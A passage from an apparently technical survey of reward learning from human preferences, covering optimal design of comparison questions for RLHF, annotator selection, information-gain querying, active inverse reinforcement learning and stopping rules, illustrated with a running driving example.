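None of these criteria accounts for where the learned reward will be used. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) derive a criterion from the reward that the final policy loses, and prove matching upper and lower bounds on that loss. Their criterion is a trace, like the expected-loss formula used earlier to decide how many trips to move. In the example with weak pairs, the expected-loss formula assigns 989 questions to the difference if the policy will drive in the town with a correlation of −0.99, but only 315 if it will stay in the original town.

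### Checking a design and building one

A theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz from 1960 gives a simple test of whether a design is D-optimal. Suppose the researcher has a list of candidate pairs and gives pair i a share πᵢ of the questions. Let zᵢ be the feature difference xᵢ multiplied by √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), and let V be the sum of πᵢ·zᵢzᵢᵀ, which is the average information per question. If the candidates cover every direction, three conditions are equivalent:

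- the shares maximise the determinant of V;
- the shares minimise the largest value of zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ on the list;
- that largest value equals d, the number of weights.

For d weights, at least one optimal design uses no more than d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, however long the list is. With ten weights, the limit is 55 pairs.

In the table, the D-optimal design gives both kinds of pair a value of 2, the number of weights. The A-optimal design gives the pair x = (1, 1) a value of about 7.5, so that design is not D-optimal.

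In the second condition, zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ is, apart from the factor p(1 − p), the variance of the predicted reward difference for pair i. A D-optimal design therefore keeps prediction errors small for pairs on the list, but the pairs that matter later may not be on it. With the 500–500 split, the standard error of the predicted reward difference is 0.09 for x = (0.1, −0.1) but 0.89 for x = (1, −1), which was not on the list.

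Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a greedy procedure that picks whole questions instead of shares. With the factor p(1 − p) added, it works as follows:

1. Start with a matrix A, the information from existing data plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, so that A has an inverse.
2. Guess the weights, and give each candidate pair the score p(1 − p)·xᵀA⁻¹x.
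3. Add the pair with the highest score to the questionnaire, and add its information p(1 − p)·xxᵀ to A.
4. Recalculate the scores and repeat until the budget runs out.

Adding a pair with score s multiplies the determinant of A by 1 + s. The next table shows the first four rounds for four candidates, with guessed weights of 1 and 1, the identity matrix as the starting point, and repeated questions allowed.

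| Candidate pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.205 | **0.205** |
| (1, −1) | **0.500** | **0.333** | **0.250** | 0.200 |
| (0.5, −0.4) | 0.102 | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| (2, 1.9) | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |

The procedure selects (1, −1) three times before a question about the sum becomes more useful. Guo and colleagues leave out p(1 − p), which is equivalent to treating the answers as measurements with constant noise. Their version would start with (2, 1.9) because it has the largest feature difference, even though the planner can already predict the answer with 98% confidence. It would then pick (1, −1).

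Finding the best set of questions is NP-hard, but the greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in the logarithm of the determinant. The guarantee is weaker for the determinant itself. If the best set would multiply the determinant by 10,000, the greedy set is only guaranteed to multiply it by about 340.

Long lists of pairs are manageable because all N(N − 1)/2 pairs are built from the same N routes. Guo and colleagues factor A⁻¹ into UᵀU and multiply each route's features by U, which stretches the weakly determined directions most. The score of a pair is then the squared distance between its two transformed routes. Their fastest version selected questions from more than 100 million pairs with 400 features in under an hour, compared with more than ten days for a simple implementation.

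### Asking about hypothetical trips

Transport economists face the same problem when they study how travellers trade time against money. Faster services usually cost more, so time saved and fare are correlated in observed trips. If every faster service costs an extra 10 euros per hour saved, observed choices mainly show whether travellers value an hour at more or less than 10 euros. Researchers therefore use stated-preference surveys, which ask people to choose between hypothetical trips. They can set the price of saving an hour at 5 euros in one question and 20 in another.

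Nobody pays the fare in a hypothetical trip, so people may choose differently than they would at a ticket machine. If they are merely less careful in the survey, the weights on money and time shrink by the same factor, and the estimated value of an hour stays the same. If they take hypothetical money less seriously than hypothetical time, the survey will overstate the value of an hour. Observed trips can't easily expose this error, because they contain little information about the combination of weights that the survey was meant to determine. A few real choices at unusual prices, such as during a temporary discount on the fast service, would help check for it.

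Some answers may not reflect a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often make up an answer on the spot or interpret the same question differently. In two data sets used to train language models, they found that inconsistencies were systematically biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. The formula p(1 − p)·xxᵀ treats inconsistency as random noise that averages out over many answers, but systematic bias does not average out.

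### Comparisons of language-model answers

Developers of language models use comparisons on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to a prompt, the developer fits a reward to their choices, and the model learns to give answers with a high reward. Designers usually treat this reward as linear in features that are the outputs of a late layer of a neural network. These features can number in the thousands and have no names, so nobody can pick out a pair such as time and clearance by hand. The information matrix works the same way with these features.

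Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, compute a D-optimal design before collecting any feedback. To avoid guessing the weights, they replace the terms that depend on them with a lower bound. They give an example where only one question on the list is informative about a certain feature. If the researcher picks questions at random, the error bound grows with the length of the list, but the bound for the optimal design depends only on the number of features.

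The tests used 2,000 questions from each of two data sets. In Nectar, with five answers per question and 100 features, the design needed 150 queries to rank answers as well as the best competing method did with 500. In the Anthropic data set, with two answers per question and 36 features, it needed 300 queries to match the best competing method's results with 1,000. The competing methods included random choice, clustering and an earlier active method. A model fitted to the real rankings supplied the feedback, so the feedback followed the assumed formula exactly. The reduction in queries may be smaller with real annotators.

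Shen and colleagues include p(1 − p), using the current reward model to estimate p. They compared eight selection rules on two Anthropic data sets, with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models stood in for human annotators. D-optimal selection, with or without counting earlier data, produced reward models that ranked new answers more accurately than the other rules did, and its results varied less between runs. It worked better in smaller batches, probably because the estimates of p were then more up to date. The paper shows these gains as learning curves and does not state how many labels were saved.

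The two approaches differ on whether to account for p(1 − p). Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design and found no benefit for pairs. Their assumptions limit the reward difference between two answers to at most 2, so p(1 − p) can vary only between 0.10 and 0.25, and ignoring it does little harm. Accounting for p(1 − p) matters more when the list includes many lopsided pairs like (2, 1.9). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that with a deep network the information matrix is a local approximation whose quality researchers have not fully studied.

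A more basic objection to D-optimal designs is that they may optimize the wrong quantity. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want to predict the preferred answer in every pair on a list. They need no more questions about a pair once its reward difference is clearly positive, even if the size of that difference is still very uncertain, but they do need more if the difference is close to zero. Their design therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its reward difference, and they report that it needs fewer labels than earlier methods.

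Aiming only to predict the answers to the pairs on the list can be counterproductive for separating collinear features. Suppose every pair has feature differences close to (1, 0.9). Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all predict the same answers, so a method with this aim can stop before learning how the weight is split between the two features. This is fine if the reward will only rank similar pairs, but a researcher who wants to use it elsewhere should keep asking questions.

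### Choosing who answers

How informative a question is also depends on who answers it. With the consistency parameter β from the previous section, one answer supplies β²·p(1 − p)·xxᵀ, where p now depends on β·w·x. For the question x = (1, −1) at weights of 1 and 1, an annotator with a β of 5 supplies 25 times as much information as one with a β of 1. For x = (1, 0.9), the more consistent annotator supplies only about one-sixtieth as much as the other, because their answer is almost certain in advance. So it makes sense to choose the question and the annotator together.

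Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this by giving each annotator a separate β for each topic. At every step, their method picks the question and annotator that together most increase the determinant. They prove that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative, and that the joint selection approaches a D-optimal design as the number of answers grows.

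A simulation with five weights, 20 annotators and 1,000 answers compared choosing both the questions and the annotators with choosing only the questions, only the annotators, or neither. The generalised variance is the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix.

| Selection | Generalised variance (×10⁻¹¹) | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and annotators | 5.6 | 1.25 |
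| Questions only | 41 | 1.48 |
| Questions only, ignoring p(1 − p) | 463 | 1.84 |
| Annotators only | 2,571 | 2.16 |
| Random | 190,035 | 3.30 |

Joint selection reduced the determinant by a factor of about 34,000, but the average error by a factor of only 2.6. The determinant multiplies the variances in five directions, so a 2.8-fold reduction in the standard error in each direction would produce the larger factor. A large improvement in the determinant is also no evidence that the weights are accurate. Even the best estimates were poor. The true weights were all 0.5 or −0.5, so estimating zero for every weight would have given an error of 1.12 (or 1.25 if the reported errors are squared, as the paper's label for them suggests).

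Liu and colleagues then used PRISM, a data set that records who made each judgement. They formed 42,306 comparisons, grouped the annotators into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics, and selected up to 5,000 comparisons to fit a reward with 3,072 features. On AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark of answer pairs, joint selection picked the better answer 91% of the time on the easy set, compared with 79% for random selection, and 81% of the time on the set that tests for length bias, compared with 68%. On programming tasks in six languages, its accuracy was 56% to 63%, compared with 53% to 58% for random selection.

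The gain was smaller when the learned reward was used to choose the best of two to four answers. With joint selection in batches of 50, the chosen answers had an average human rating of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for random selection. Choosing only the questions gave 68.4, slightly worse than random.

The method depends on good estimates of β, which also require labelled comparisons. To make β identifiable, Liu and colleagues assume that every cluster of annotators is equally consistent on the first topic. Adding errors to β in a simulation did little harm, but the simulation only included errors that made annotators seem more consistent than they were. The model allows annotators to differ in consistency but not in priorities, so it doesn't address pooling people who weight features differently.

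### Pairs that do not exist

A design can only use pairs that someone can show to the annotator. The limit that the two planning runs in the first section set on a driver's trips also applies to the annotator's answers. If no two routes in the town differ along the weakly determined combination, no pair can separate the features.

The researcher then has to change the map, or describe a route that does not exist and accept the risks of a hypothetical question. The described route still has to be possible. If clearance is a fixed function of time saved, a question that changes only one of them describes an impossible route, and the answer depends on what the person imagines.

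The same limit affects language models, but less visibly. Liu and colleagues give an example with three features, two of which depend only on the prompt. Those two cancel in every comparison between answers to the same prompt, so only the third weight is identifiable. The common convention that the weights sum to zero does not recover the other two. These weights do not matter when choosing among answers to one prompt, but comparing answers to different prompts could reveal them, if people can judge such pairs sensibly. Shen and colleagues found that allowing these comparisons usually made every selection rule more efficient.

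Other features are hard to separate only because answers that have one without the other are rare. Suppose a model's longer answers are nearly always more thorough, but one answer in 200 is short and thorough. If the model generates two answers per prompt, about 1% of prompts will get a short, thorough answer. If it generates 20, about 10% will. Han and colleagues recommend generating a large pool of answers and labelling only the most informative pairs, since generating text costs little compared with human judgement. In their experiments on film reviews and the Anthropic data, this needed fewer labels than common ways of choosing pairs. But a larger pool doesn't help if the model never produces an answer that separates the features.

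An agent has to reach a situation before anyone can compare trajectories from it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) generates candidate trajectories by randomised exploration. Its algorithm repeatedly draws reward weights from a distribution around the current estimate, trains a policy for each draw, and records trajectories from that policy and a reference policy. The distribution is widest along directions in which the weights are poorly determined. If time and clearance are nearly collinear, one draw may therefore put more weight on time and another more on clearance, and the resulting policies will take routes that separate the two features if such routes exist.

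The algorithm collects pairs until asking about all of them would increase the determinant by a chosen factor. It then picks questions greedily, stopping early if a smaller set reaches the same determinant as asking about every pair once. People can answer the whole batch at the same time. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, where the simulator's reward generated the answers, this version performed best in ten runs and needed far fewer questions than the versions that asked about every pair. In the worst case, the number of questions still has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

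## Choosing the next question from what is still uncertain

A questionnaire written in advance depends on a guess at the weights, and a bad guess can waste many of the questions. A researcher who chooses each question after seeing the previous answer can correct the guess along the way, but the person answering has to wait while a computer updates the estimate and searches for the next pair.

### The adaptive loop

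Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, describe the researcher's knowledge as a belief, which is a probability distribution over weights. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of plausible weights from the belief.
2. For each candidate question, calculate how likely each answer is under each set of weights in the sample, and combine these probabilities into a score.
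3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Multiply the probability of each set of weights by the probability it gave to the actual answer, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

The loop looks only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence of questions is NP-hard.

Methods differ mainly in the score. Let P(q|w) be the probability of answer q under weights w, and p̄(q) its average over the sample. Volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017, chooses the question with the largest value of

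1 − Σ_q p̄(q)².

Before the rescaling in step 4, answer q reduces the total belief from 1 to p̄(q). The score is the average amount of belief that an answer removes.

Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the weights. It can be calculated from the answers alone, as

H(p̄) − average over w of H(P(·|w)),

where H is the entropy, −Σ p·log₂p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an answer that is certain in advance has none. The first term measures how unsure the researcher is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, given their own weights.

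Suppose the weights for time and clearance are equally likely to be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. The table gives scores for five questions, where x is again the first route's features minus the second's. The last column gives each question's information gain after the driver answers x = (3, −3) by choosing the faster route.

| Question x | Volume removal | Information gain at the start (bits) | Information gain after one answer (bits) |
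|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.23 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| (1, −3) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| (3, −3) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

The first question shows the driver two identical routes. The driver's choice is random whatever the weights are, so it reveals nothing about them, yet the question gets the highest possible score for volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues prove that with K options the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, and that K copies of the same trajectory always reach this limit. Volume removal favors questions whose answers are hard to predict, whether because the researcher doesn't know the weights or because the person has no preference. Information gain subtracts the second kind of uncertainty, so identical routes get the lowest possible score.

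After the first answer, weights of 2 and 0 have a probability of about two thirds, and weights of 1 and 1 about one third. The best question is now (1, −3), because a driver with the first weights would probably take the faster route and a driver with the second would probably take the other.

### When the best questions are easy to answer

The question (3, −3) has a higher information gain than (1, −1), partly because the driver can answer it more reliably. With weights of 2 and 0, the driver picks the faster route 99.8% of the time for (3, −3) and 88% of the time for (1, −1). The question (1, 0.9) is also fairly easy, but it provides almost no information because all three sets of weights predict the same answer.

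A question counts as easy here if its options differ greatly in reward, even if comparing them is tiring, as it can be with two long videos of a robot.

The preference for easy questions also fades as the researcher learns more. When the belief is narrow, the information gain is approximately ½·p(1 − p)·xᵀΣx in nats, where Σ is the covariance of the belief. This is half the score used by the greedy procedure in the previous section, so the two methods rank questions in the same order. Among questions with the same xᵀΣx, the best is the one the person finds hardest to decide. For example, if the weights are centered on 1 and 1, and their difference divided by √2 has a standard deviation of 0.1, the person is about equally likely to give either answer to the question (1, −1), and the answer is worth about 0.004 bits.

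Bıyık and colleagues use these falling values to decide when to stop. They assign each question a penalty in bits and stop when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. As with the methods in the previous section that aim only to predict answers, stopping is not evidence that the weights are known. For example, if the only available pairs resemble (1, 0.9), the loop stops immediately.

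### Early experiments with demonstrations and comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues begin with demonstrations and then ask comparison questions. They measured accuracy by how closely the sampled weights matched the true weights in direction. One demonstration followed by ten comparisons chosen by volume removal was as accurate as 30 comparisons alone in simulated driving, 35 in a lunar landing and 20 in a robot-arm task. Three demonstrations gave worse results than one on the robot arm, probably because good demonstrations were hard to give there and poor ones concentrated the belief on the wrong weights.

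They then asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal, stay low and avoid a box. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In simulation, these amounts of data had produced similar accuracy. People significantly preferred the system that used comparisons.

The rewards learned from demonstrations had often put too much weight on avoiding the box. In a test where the box stood closer to the robot, some of the robots trained this way did not reach for the goal. A wrong split of weight between features would cause this kind of failure, and Bıyık and colleagues suggest that more varied training environments would have helped. Comparisons reduced the problem, but each one took about 45 seconds to generate, and people did not find the system easier to use.

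A further set of experiments compared information gain with volume removal. Information gain learned faster in all four simulated tasks. In user studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm, participants answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the two simulated tasks they less often reported that they couldn't tell the options apart. They also preferred the resulting behaviour. Adding an "about equal" answer made volume removal much better, since questions comparing identical trajectories no longer had the top score, but information gain still did better.

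The paper also presents a proof that starting with demonstrations is at least as informative as asking comparison questions first. A demonstration that the person would give anyway is equally informative at any time, but the researcher can choose a better question after seeing it. This argument is sound for one question, but for a series it also requires the greedy choices to be jointly at least as good as any others, which is not guaranteed.

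### Asking several questions at once

Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, address the waiting time by choosing several questions before receiving any answers. Several people with similar preferences can then answer in parallel. The questions with the highest individual scores often make a poor batch, because they may all ask about the same trade-off. Their main method therefore draws batches from a distribution that favours both informativeness and diversity.

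Even a well-chosen batch loses some information. In the table, asking (3, −3) and choosing the second question after the answer gives 1.08 bits on average. (If the driver picks the route with more clearance, the best second question is the mirror image of (1, −3).) If the researcher has to fix both questions in advance, the best pair from the table is (3, −3) asked twice, which gives 0.96 bits. Losing about a tenth of the information may be worthwhile if it halves the number of times people have to wait.

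### Rewards with many parameters

The same score works for nonlinear rewards. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that treats trajectories with similar features as having similar rewards. In its mini-golf task, a robot can hit the ball towards several targets, which a person may rank in any order. This model needs only speed and angle to describe a shot, while a linear reward would need several more features. Because the model is more flexible, more must be learned from the comparisons, and the paper restricts the method to a small number of features to keep the computation manageable.

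Neural networks have far too many parameters to sample them all. Subspace inference samples them along only a few directions in parameter space, such as those in which the parameters moved most during training, and keeps them fixed in all other directions. The adaptive loop therefore needs much less computation.

When features are collinear, the subspace should include the eigenvectors of the information matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, even if the parameters have barely moved along them. Suppose the driver's trips have moved an estimate from zero along the sum of the two weights, and the subspace contains only that direction. Every sampled set of weights then puts equal weight on time and clearance, and so gives each answer to the question (1, −1) a probability of one half. The question's computed information gain is therefore zero, even though it is the one the researcher should ask.

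### Choosing where a demonstration starts

A researcher can use information gain to choose demonstrations too. Within one environment, the simplest thing to vary is the starting state. If the driver always sets off from home, the ring road may always be best. If the driver starts from a car park between the market and the river, they might have to choose between a fast street and a quiet lane.

For this problem, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score each starting state s by

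average over r and τ of [log p(τ | r, s) − log p(τ | s)],

where r is a reward drawn from the belief and τ is a trajectory that a demonstrator with that reward might produce. The first term is the log-probability of the trajectory under its own reward, and the second uses its average probability over all the sampled rewards. A starting state has a high score if different rewards lead to noticeably different trajectories from it. To estimate the score, the researcher simulates trajectories for each sampled reward. Concentrating the simulations on the most promising starting states gave the same result in their tests with about half the computation.

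They compared this score with an earlier rule by Kweon and colleagues, which selects trajectories whose actions are hardest to predict. Their six-by-six grid contains a "jail" that the agent cannot leave. Every action there has the same result, so the demonstrator chooses at random, and the earlier rule always selects jail as the starting point for a demonstration. It fails for the same reason that volume removal selects identical routes. Information gain performed better than the earlier rule, random choice and two other baselines.

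A whole trajectory revealed more than a single action, but trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and the same number of separately chosen single actions revealed more than a trajectory did. The better option depends on whether a person finds it easier to drive for a minute or to say what they would do in nine unrelated situations.

Changing the starting state does not remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. In the setting of the rank test, each starting state shows another part of the same policy, so the researcher still needs to vary the dynamics.

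### A guarantee for the policy

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give what they describe as the first guarantee for active IRL with a noisy demonstrator. They aim for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that, under the learner's belief about the reward, it falls less than ε short of the best possible reward with probability at least 1 − δ.

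The PAC-EIG score measures information about the policy's mistakes rather than about the reward. It compares the current policy's action in each state with every alternative and classifies the loss as zero, small or large. The next demonstration then starts from the state where it should reveal the most about these classes.

The proof has three steps. If no policy meets the PAC condition, some state must have a probability of at least δ/|S| that the current action is seriously wrong. A demonstrator would behave differently in that state depending on whether the action is right, so observing one action there supplies at least

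δ·(1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4·|A|²·(|A| − 1)³·|S|)

units of information, where β is the demonstrator's consistency and the other symbols are as before. The initial uncertainty about the classes is at most ln 3·|S|·|A|·(|A| − 1), so dividing this by the minimum gain per observation limits the expected number of observations.

For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a β of 4, and ε and δ both 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion. In an experiment on a grid this size, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the same accuracy within 50 observations. This guarantee, like the earlier ones, is too loose for planning.

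Like the regret rule for choosing environments, PAC-EIG does not reduce uncertainty that has no effect on behaviour, so in the original town it would leave the split between time and clearance unknown. For learning the reward itself, Bajgar and colleagues recommend the score from their other paper. The two scores did about equally well on both aims in a grid where any state could be the start. With only two possible starting states, the weighted policy-based version produced much better behaviour.

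### Looking for features that the demonstrator neglected

All these methods assume that demonstrations reflect every feature the person cares about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study people who neglect a feature they care about. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and ignore how close it passes to a laptop. A reward fitted in the ordinary way would then give the distance to the laptop no weight.

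Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations. How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature and the environment, so the researcher first simulates demonstrators who pursue every possible subset of the features. The simulations give two distributions of each feature's variance, one for when demonstrators pursue the feature and one for when they ignore it. ASQ compares the variances in the real demonstrations with these distributions to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model (GPT-5.2 in their experiments) removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.

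The robot then names the neglected feature, for example by saying that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that account for it. The final fit assumes that the person neglected this feature in the first demonstrations and attended mainly to it in the new ones.

In simulation, a seven-joint arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. Ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of four relevant features, and up to five more targeted the features ASQ selected. ASQ recovered the reward faster than two baselines that chose features at random, though its advantage was smaller for some pairs of features. It came close to a version that was given the features the demonstrator had neglected.

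Twelve people then guided a real arm by hand. Before giving three new demonstrations, they either received no guidance, watched the robot's current behaviour, or were told which feature the robot was uncertain about. The study measured the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, scaled by the range of true rewards in the test set. This score rose by 0.021 when people were told the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after they watched the robot (both differences p < 0.001).

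Much of the gain came from the assumption about attention in the final fit. Without it, the score also fell when the robot named the feature, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the assumption to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation did change people's behavior, since most reported concentrating on the named feature and the other features varied more. But the study gives only weak evidence that the new demonstrations were more informative in themselves. People did not find the task significantly less demanding. Five preferred the explanation, five watching the robot and two no guidance.

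### Neglect or indifference

Wide variation means something different here than in the information matrix, where a feature has to vary for the demonstrations to reveal its weight. If clearance varies freely and independently of time, the ordinary model gives it a weight close to zero. More demonstrations of the same kind only reduce the uncertainty around that estimate, even though it may be wrong.

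Merker and colleagues multiply each feature's weight θᵢ by an attention coefficient βᵢ, and demonstrations reveal only the product. A product of zero for clearance can mean that the driver doesn't care about clearance or wasn't paying attention to it. Drivers of both kinds take each route with the same probability, so no statistic of the recorded trips can distinguish them. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that only the follow-up request can distinguish them.

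The experiments do not show whether the request succeeds. In simulation, the neglected features always mattered to the demonstrator, and the language model was used to remove the irrelevant ones. In the user study, participants heard all four objectives before each condition, so none of them had a reason to be indifferent. An indifferent person might keep away from the laptop after being asked about it because they take the request as a hint that they should. The fit would then give the feature a weight that doesn't reflect the person's preferences. Merker and colleagues suggest asking first whether the feature matters, which seems an easy precaution, but they leave this to future work.

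Narrow variation can mislead too, especially when features are nearly collinear. Suppose the ring road is better than the centre by one unit of both time and clearance. A driver who gives time a weight of 4 and clearance a weight of 0 takes the ring road on 98% of trips, so each feature has a variance of 0.018, compared with 0.25 for a driver who chooses at random. The driver seems to pursue clearance carefully but actually ignores it. Weights of 2 and 2, or 0 and 4, would give the same variances. ASQ treats the variances as independent once it knows which features the demonstrator pursued, and the paper lists this as a limitation because real features are often correlated.

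The rule also works only if preferences reduce variation. If the features of the available trajectories follow a normal distribution, an entropy-regularised demonstrator's weights shift the averages but not the variances. The variance falls only when the demonstrator comes close to the best value the environment allows. Before relying on the rule, a researcher should check that the two simulated distributions for each feature are clearly separate.

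### Using the diagnosis to choose comparisons

Asking for more demonstrations means asking someone to repeat a task they already found difficult. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses comparisons instead. It builds a new starting belief from the same diagnosis. This belief keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-demonstrated features, discards what they suggested about neglected ones, and puts the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically selects questions about them.

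They tested this with simulated people in two scenes, one with the coffee cup and one with a utensil near a stove. The main baseline was ordinary active comparison, which starts from the belief learned from the demonstrations. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new starting belief raised the normalised reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene with two neglected features. Correcting only the irrelevant features gave part of the improvement, so discarding the misleading evidence about neglected features also helped.

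The robot can also tell the person which features to concentrate on when answering. In simulation, this helped at first, but when there was one neglected feature, the results got worse as the questions continued. The simulated person ignored every other feature, so the answers didn't show how to weigh the neglected feature against the rest, which is the information missing when features are nearly collinear. For example, a driver who attends only to clearance will prefer the route with more clearance, however slow it is. To learn how much time the driver would give up for more clearance, the researcher has to let the driver consider both features.

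A study with twelve people tested each starting belief with and without explanations. After ten questions on each of two tasks, the new belief and the explanations had both improved the learned reward (each p < 0.001), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload. But participants' rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly, and one participant said it was unclear how much priority the named feature should have over the others.

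Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of the 12 people who guided the arm by hand in the earlier study. Physical demand was much lower for answering comparisons (3.8) than for guiding the arm (31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 versus 24.2), but that difference was not significant.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Both user studies gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so the effect of a wrong diagnosis on real people is unknown. Simulations show part of the effect. The robot recovered the reward more slowly when it asked for demonstrations of randomly chosen features, which were often the wrong ones. When the second method wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence, and its reward estimate was worse until the answers replaced that evidence.

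The opposite mistake, classifying a neglected feature as well demonstrated, is probably more harmful. The belief then stays concentrated on a weight near zero, so information gain rarely selects questions about that feature because there is little uncertainty to reduce. If the robot also tells the person to concentrate on other features, the fit treats the answers as containing no information about this one.

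Suppose the true weight of a feature is 1, but the current estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. That is equivalent to 100 units of information in favour of the wrong value. A comparison in which only this feature differs, by one unit, provides at most 0.25 units, so moving the estimate halfway to the truth would take roughly 400 answers. Wrongly classifying a relevant feature as irrelevant creates the same problem.

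A wider starting belief for every feature would reduce the damage but require a few more questions. A researcher can also reserve some questions for features that the method classifies as settled. Merker and colleagues suggest updating the diagnosis as answers arrive but haven't yet tested this.

### Choosing the environment together with the question

Even with a correct belief, a learner cannot ask a good question if the environment contains no good pair to compare. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the environment and the comparison together in *CRED*, much as other researchers choose environments for demonstrations. The environments can be imaginary, such as a map of the same road network with gravel in place of grass.

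For each environment it considers, CRED samples weights from the belief and keeps a few that point in very different directions. It then plans the best trajectory for each and calculates the information gain of every pair of trajectories. An outer search looks for the environment whose best pair has the highest information gain. Each evaluation requires several planning runs, so the search uses a statistical model of the results so far to decide which environment to try next.

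The driving example shows why both parts matter. In the original town, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all lead to the ring road, so CRED would plan three identical trajectories, and comparing any two would have an information gain of zero. In an imagined town, a street past a school might save three more units of time than a lane but have three units less clearance. The first and last sets of weights would then lead to different routes, and comparing those routes would have an information gain of 0.65 bits, as in the table.

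The original town also has a fast street through the market and a slow lane along the river. Comparing them could separate the weights without changing the map, but CRED would miss that pair because neither route is best under any of the three sets of weights. A researcher could add such routes to the candidates by planning directly for the weakly determined combination of features, as in the two planning runs in the first section.

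Tung and colleagues tested CRED on a lunar lander with adjustable wind, a robot arm above a table with movable objects, and a delivery robot on roads with different surfaces. They report that CRED learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and that people in a user study found it less demanding. Because the environments are imaginary, the answers carry the same risk as answers to other hypothetical questions.

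## Checking that the weights are determined and correct

The researcher has to decide when to stop varying the towns, drivers or questions, and whether to trust the resulting weights. The information matrix shows how well the data determine the weights but not whether they are correct, because every calculation with it assumes that the model of the driver is right.

### Deciding when to stop

After each batch of trips, the researcher fits the weights again and recomputes the summed information matrix at the new estimate. Suppose the researcher has recorded 90 trips in the first town and ten in a town where time saved and clearance are uncorrelated. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue is then 10.9, and each weight has a standard error of 0.22, so a 95% interval extends 0.43 on either side of the estimate. If both estimates are 1, the data rule out a driver who ignores pedestrians, but not one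 who cares twice as much about time as about clearance.

The matrix usually comes from simulated trips, and simulation noise can give an unidentifiable direction a very small nonzero eigenvalue, making it look slightly informative. Villin and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero.

The researcher next converts the remaining uncertainty into lost reward where the policy will be used. In the third town, where the correlation is −0.99, the expected loss from these data is 0.09 units per trip. But because the loss depends on the square of an uncertain error, it has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 0.35. To be 95% sure of losing less than 0.1, the researcher needs about 38 units of information along the weak direction instead of ten, which means moving 38 of the 100 trips to the uncorrelated town instead of nine.

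*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) turns this idea into a stopping rule that does not need the quadratic approximation. The robot draws many sets of weights from its posterior. For each set, it calculates how much reward its current policy would lose if those weights were the true ones, as a percentage of the gap between the best policy and a random one. It stops asking for demonstrations once a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, is below a chosen threshold.

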